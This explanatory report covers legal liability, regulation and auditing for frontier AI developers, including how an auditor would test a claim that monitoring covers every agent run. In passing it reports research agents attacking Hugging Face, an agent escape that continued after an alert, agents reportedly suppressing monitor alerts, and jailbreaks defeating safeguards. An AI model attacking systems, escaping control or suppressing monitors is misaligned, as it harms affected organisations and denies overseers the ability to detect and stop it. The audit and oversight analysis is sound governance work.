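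The Commission's position looks stronger for some models than for others, because the exclusion fits the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the exclusion covers the research model, developers would have the fewest duties for the kind of model on which OpenAI had the fewest safeguards. The Commission also could not yet fine anyone under these rules when the attack took place in July, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

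On the day the new prohibition took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they had done to stop "nudification" apps from spreading on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission made these requests under a separate law on online platforms, and its guidelines on the prohibition were still in draft.

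### How a risk assessment becomes evidence

A person harmed by an AI system can also sue. In a US negligence case, the claimant must generally show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A risk register can greatly help the claimant show that the harm was foreseeable. The support agent's company would struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted a wrongful deletion when its own register had listed that risk.

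The record does not prove that the company was careless. Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula: a failure to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In the earlier example of the company's engineering choices, a confirmation step for the programming interface would take eight weeks and prevent 24 losses a year. If a week of engineering costs $10,000 and each loss costs a customer $5,000, the step would cost $80,000 and prevent $120,000 of harm in its first year. Leaving it out would look negligent. But if the company had already built the 48-hour undo window, and that would rescue 18 of the 24 records, the step would prevent only $30,000 of harm. A dated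 record of this reasoning could then become part of the company's defence.

A company's records hurt its defence most when they show that it understood a serious danger, had a cheap remedy and did not use it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court considered the case of a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the court described a set of improvements that would have cost about $15 a car. It upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are awarded on top of the victim's compensation.

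California similarly argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, but OpenAI disputes this. The dates in OpenAI's technical report would be important evidence for either side.

### Claiming a safeguard that was not in force

A company can also break the law through what it says about a safeguard, even if nobody has been injured. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

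The claim "Every deletion requires human confirmation" would be false for the support agent. "We use human confirmation to protect your records" is literally true, but it could still be deceptive, because the FTC considers the overall impression and many customers would assume the protection covered every route. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. If a brochure said that confirmation prevents 75% of wrongful deletions, the company would need a test to support that figure, and the test would have to match the product customers use.

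The FTC has brought such cases over claims about which safeguard was in place and how well a product worked. In 2020 it alleged that the video-call company Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption, which keeps everyone except the participants from reading a call, while holding keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. Zoom did use encryption, but a weaker form than it had advertised. The company settled without a fine and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments. In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test on general text had found it to be 53% accurate.

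Section 5 is a fairly weak deterrent to a first offence, because the FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty until a company violates an earlier order or a specific rule. SB 53 adds a penalty for a first misleading statement about a developer's framework. However, both laws create the most legal risk for companies that make specific claims, because it is hard to accuse a company of lying about a safeguard it never mentioned.

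Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency can open an investigation without proof of wrongdoing. A year earlier, it had ordered seven companies with AI chatbots, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor for harm to children. It issued those orders under a power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting any particular company.

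### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months and that OpenAI could have recognised the danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations or alerted a person.

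If that is true, OpenAI had a detector that worked on many messages but was not connected to any response strong enough to protect him. The complaint also alleges that the same technology scored an image he sent on his last day at 0%. That would be a failure of detection, which would need a different remedy. A court would want the company's logs to establish which scores its systems produced at the time and what each was supposed to trigger.

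OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. It attributed the harm at least partly to misuse and to use it could not have foreseen. The answer describes a safeguard that operated many times, so the dispute is partly about whether it is adequate to urge someone to get help and then continue the conversation.

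OpenAI's public statements are relevant to foreseeability. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. This supports the claim that the weakness was real, but it does not show when OpenAI learned of it. The parents later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm before their son's death. If they could prove that, the case would concern a decision to weaken a safeguard as well as a failure to build one.

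### Developer, deployer and test contractor

When several companies contribute to a harm, the one that deals with the customer is often the easiest to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A supplier may be liable too. In a Florida case over another teenager's death, a judge in 2025 let claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google, which the claimant said had supplied part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide the blame.

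The AI Act assigns some duties in advance. A business that changes another company's AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the original provider must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools for high-risk systems must agree in writing on what information and help they will give. Tools offered under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. These rules will prevent some disputes over who is responsible, but like the other high-risk duties, they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

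The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. That is sensible for small changes, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the original developer may never see the altered version.

A safeguard failure can also involve a test contractor. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave Claude real internet access during evaluations that were supposed to be simulated. In the United States, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, with exceptions for unusually dangerous work. The company remains liable for its own negligence, so an injured organisation could argue that Anthropic should itself have checked before each test that the environment was isolated. In the EU, Article 55 places its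 duties on the provider, and its text does not transfer them to a contractor.

Suppose a California court awards $1 million in economic damages and finds the developer 60% at fault, the contractor 30% and the deployer 10%. When several defendants are liable for the same harm, California generally lets the victim collect the full economic loss from any of them. If the contractor is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the contractor's $300,000 share as well as its own $600,000. A developer therefore has a financial reason to check a contractor's safeguards, even if their contract says the contractor will pay for any mistake.

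### The incentive not to look

A company may prefer not to write a risk assessment that could help a claimant. Lawyers sometimes advise employees to discuss problems by phone or to route safety reviews through the legal department in the hope of keeping them confidential. In a hypothetical example, a company suspects a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing serious harm this year. If the harm occurs, the company expects to pay $2 million if it never investigated and $10 million if a document shows that it knew. A repair would cost $300,000 and cut the chance of harm to 1%.

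| Choice | Repair | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Look, then leave the flaw | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Look, then repair it | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The company saves $200,000 by not looking, although the public would be much safer if it looked and repaired the flaw.

The example probably overstates the benefit of ignorance. Negligence law considers what a company should have known as well as what it did know, and many AI risks are in public catalogues. A court may also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But punitive damages often depend on what managers actually knew, so the incentive to stay ignorant is unlikely to disappear.

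A duty to assess raises the cost of not investigating. If failing to investigate carried a $3 million fine and regulators caught one offender in five, that would bring the expected cost of not investigating to $800,000, twice the cost of investigating and repairing. Articles 9 and 55 impose such duties. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, adds to the pressure on companies. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. A company with a duty to assess can still produce a shallow assessment, so someone has to be able to recognise one.

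A safe harbour reduces the penalty for companies that look for flaws in their own systems. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attacks on its own system. In the invented example, a safe harbour that limited damages to $2 million for companies that look and repair would lower their expected cost to $320,000. That is still more than the expected cost of not looking, so the safe harbour would work only alongside a duty to assess. If it also protected companies that found the flaw and left it alone, leaving it would cost only $200,000, and companies would have no financial reason to repair it.

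Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's long-standing audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a penalty if it finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Aviation has a comparable arrangement for pilots, who can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Neither scheme stops an injured person from suing, which seems right, since the victim did not agree to these terms.

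Whistleblower protection helps when employees have found a risk and managers don't want to record it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who saw agents reaching the internet might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so it may not cover a report of an unsafe test.

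## Can outside auditors verify that safeguards are in force?

A regulator can recognise a shallow risk assessment only if someone independent has compared it with the systems it describes. Published documents rarely allow that comparison. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that, as in financial auditing, an outsider should examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The auditor would check whether a developer's statements about safety and security are true, and would compare the developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

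They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor who tested ChatGPT's filters in June 2026 might have found them working and learned nothing about the research agents that were about to attack Hugging Face. A company can also protect its public product well while leaving its model weights exposed.

### Four levels of assurance

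Some audits last three weeks and others could last years, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much they can rely on an audit's findings.

| Level | Access | Taken on trust | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system from outside, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says, including that practice matches the documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system |
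| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor would probably notice negligence or selective reporting in the areas examined |
| 3, high | Several years; all models, any process or decision, and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
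| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The auditor would detect deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company |

The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

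In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Leading developers could easily afford any of these, so limited access and a shortage of trained auditors are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

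Several authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI models and would be obvious candidates for this work. This is a reason for some caution about the authors' forecasts of what auditors will soon be able to do.

### An audit of "monitoring covers every agent run"

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every agent run, meaning each time an AI agent works on a task. The auditor first has to settle what counts as a run. If the developer leaves out short runs, or runs that engineers start by hand, the claim could be true and still mislead most readers. Once they agree on a definition, the auditor would ask for five things.

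| Request | What it can show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of runs | How many runs there were, and in which environments | Runs on machines that the inventory leaves out |
| Configuration records | The monitor was on for each type of run | A setting that someone changed between two records |
| A random sample of logs | The monitor recorded the sampled runs | Rare gaps, and actions that the logs do not capture |
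| A planted test event | The monitor catches that behaviour in that environment | Harmful behaviour that looks different |
| Alert response times | How quickly staff acted on the alerts they received | Incidents that set off no alert |

Suppose the inventory lists 200,000 runs in a month, and the auditor picks 299 at random and finds a monitoring record for each. By the formula for clean samples, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than 1% of runs. That still allows for nearly 2,000 missed runs, and the developer claimed that the monitor covered every run. Because both lists are digital, a script can instead check all 200,000 runs against the monitor's records. If it finds 1,400 runs without a record, all from a research team that uses an old template, coverage is 99.3%. The developer's claim is then false, and the missing runs may be among the riskiest.

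The script can check only the runs in the inventory. To look for others, the auditor can compare the inventory with the developer's records of computing use. If the listed runs account for 94% of the computing power that agents used, the remaining 6% would be enough for about 12,800 more runs of average size:

200,000 × 6 ÷ 94 ≈ 12,766

There may be an innocent explanation, such as crashed jobs, but the auditor should see evidence for it.

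For the planted event, an agent could try to contact a harmless outside address that the auditor controls. The auditor should repeat this in every environment without warning the staff on call, and record when the alert arrives, when a person starts reviewing it and when the run stops. All three times matter because a quick review does not always mean a quick stop. In OpenAI's September escape, staff reviewed the alert quickly, but the run allegedly continued for two hours.

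At level 1, the auditor could plant events in the customer product and read a description of the monitor, but would have to trust the developer about everything else. At level 2, the auditor could also sample logs, inspect settings and interview the people who answer alerts. These checks would probably expose the old template if the sample included the research team's logs. A developer that hid a separate group of machines could still pass.

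A level 3 auditor could run the matching script every day and follow up any unexplained computing use, so hiding many runs would be difficult. But the auditor would still rely on the monitor's own records, and might miss the problem if an agent had suppressed the alerts, as some OpenAI agents reportedly could. At level 4, tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips would make it much harder for the company or its agents to alter the evidence.

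Someone also has to read the logs. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, later wrote that the AI agents they had used to read the records often produced analysis that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A script can reliably match two lists, but deciding whether an agent's behaviour deserved an alert takes much more judgement.

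### What internal audit can add

Some of these checks would be easier for the company's own employees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit team that reports directly to the board. The team's head, the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan. This arrangement protects the auditors' independence because the manager who runs the monitoring system cannot remove that system from the plan or rewrite the findings.

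The team could check whether a model's behaviour and filters meet safety objectives (the model level), whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live operation (the system level), and who can approve a release or override an objection (the governance level). The monitoring claim falls mainly under the system level, where ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance to go out of date slowest and findings about models fastest, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

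Internal auditors can see trade secrets without the company releasing them to outsiders, and can return the following month to check a fix. A company can also hire outside specialists to work under its own audit chief, which Gomez and colleagues think gives it more flexibility over who sees sensitive material. They found little evidence that checks at frontier developers yet covered company-wide governance, which fits the low scores for internal audit in the SaferAI study.

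Internal audit depends heavily on the board. If the founder dominates the company, directors may not want to hear that a launch should wait, and auditors whose pay and careers depend on the company may hesitate to tell them. The public may never see the report. Internal audit is therefore a good way for a company to find the 1,400 unmonitored runs, but it does little to convince outsiders that none remain.

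### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their offices as "embedded evaluators". Amodei proposed the idea on 12 September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Such access would help evaluators check the monitoring claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the coverage of a company's monitors as an example of a risk factor outside the model. Testers who receive only the finished model therefore cannot assess whether the monitors cover all the company's deployments.

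The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people who spoke to the agency, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

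Of the two, Anthropic went further. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Newer partners have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

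METR had already begun a separate project that shows how much access matters. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to check what Anthropic had written about AI speeding up its research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report had understated how fast the work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but could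 not check its facts against independent data.

OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
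|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader test of the monitors still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
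| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

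Suppose an engineer told an Apollo assessor that some research runs had no monitor. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers would learn only that Apollo had been unable to settle a question.

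Thezvi welcomed the four projects but argued that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. That seems right based on the announced terms. Apollo and METR may well find out how good OpenAI's monitors are, but nobody has yet agreed to count the runs that had no monitor. Transluce's six-week project was due to end in January 2027 and Apollo's four-month project after that, so in December 2026 it was too early to judge what either would find.

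### New York City's hiring law

A law can require audits instead of leaving companies to negotiate them. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software.

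For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit might use no such software, might have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more, or might be ignoring the law.

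The published audits may not be typical. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, which was weak evidence of compliance because job applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer has used. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

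Frontier AI has few enough developers that a regulator could list them by name and easily notice a missing audit. Omissions would be harder to notice within each company, where managers decide which models and runs are in scope. A developer could call an agent a "research script" and leave it out of the inventory, much as an employer can decide that its software only assists. If companies had to record every exclusion with a reason and a signature, auditors could at least check those records.

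### Objections to auditing

Audits of AI can go out of date quickly, sometimes before a product goes on sale. In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Settings also change after release. In the earlier example, each of 20 environments had a 2% chance a month of losing its filter. If an auditor found all 20 filters working, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one was missing a month later (1 − 0.98²⁰).

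Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of checks by how fast things change, with governance reviewed every six or twelve months, a further review after each release or serious incident, and settings checked constantly by automated tools. A finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held. This answers the objection well for coverage, which a script can recheck every night. It works less well for jailbreaks, because finding a new one may take skilled people hours or weeks each time the model changes.

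Auditors' financial ties to developers are a harder problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the developers they assess, but they still need those developers to give them access, and a developer could decline to invite them back after a harsh report.

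An experiment outside AI suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment does not show what changing payment alone would do. Brundage and colleagues would require outside funding only from level 3 upwards, though they want developers and auditors to explore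 alternatives sooner.

Trade secrets can limit what auditors publish even when they have generous access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern about research methods. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but readers had to trust its judgement rather than check the evidence themselves. The monitoring claim requires much less secrecy, because a competitor would gain very little from learning that a monitor covered 99.3% of runs.

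Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. Secrecy would then hurt the company, unless it could hire a more lenient auditor.

Checklists can turn an audit into the ritual that Power described. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want auditors to choose their own measures and follow up anything odd. They also want standard procedures, accreditation and a body that inspects the auditors. These would make worthless audits harder to sell, but could also push cautious auditors back towards the checklist, because ticking every item is easy to defend if something goes wrong. The inspecting body could reduce that temptation by testing results as well as paperwork. For example, it could arrange with a developer to switch off the monitor on a few harmless runs, then check whether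 the auditor noticed.
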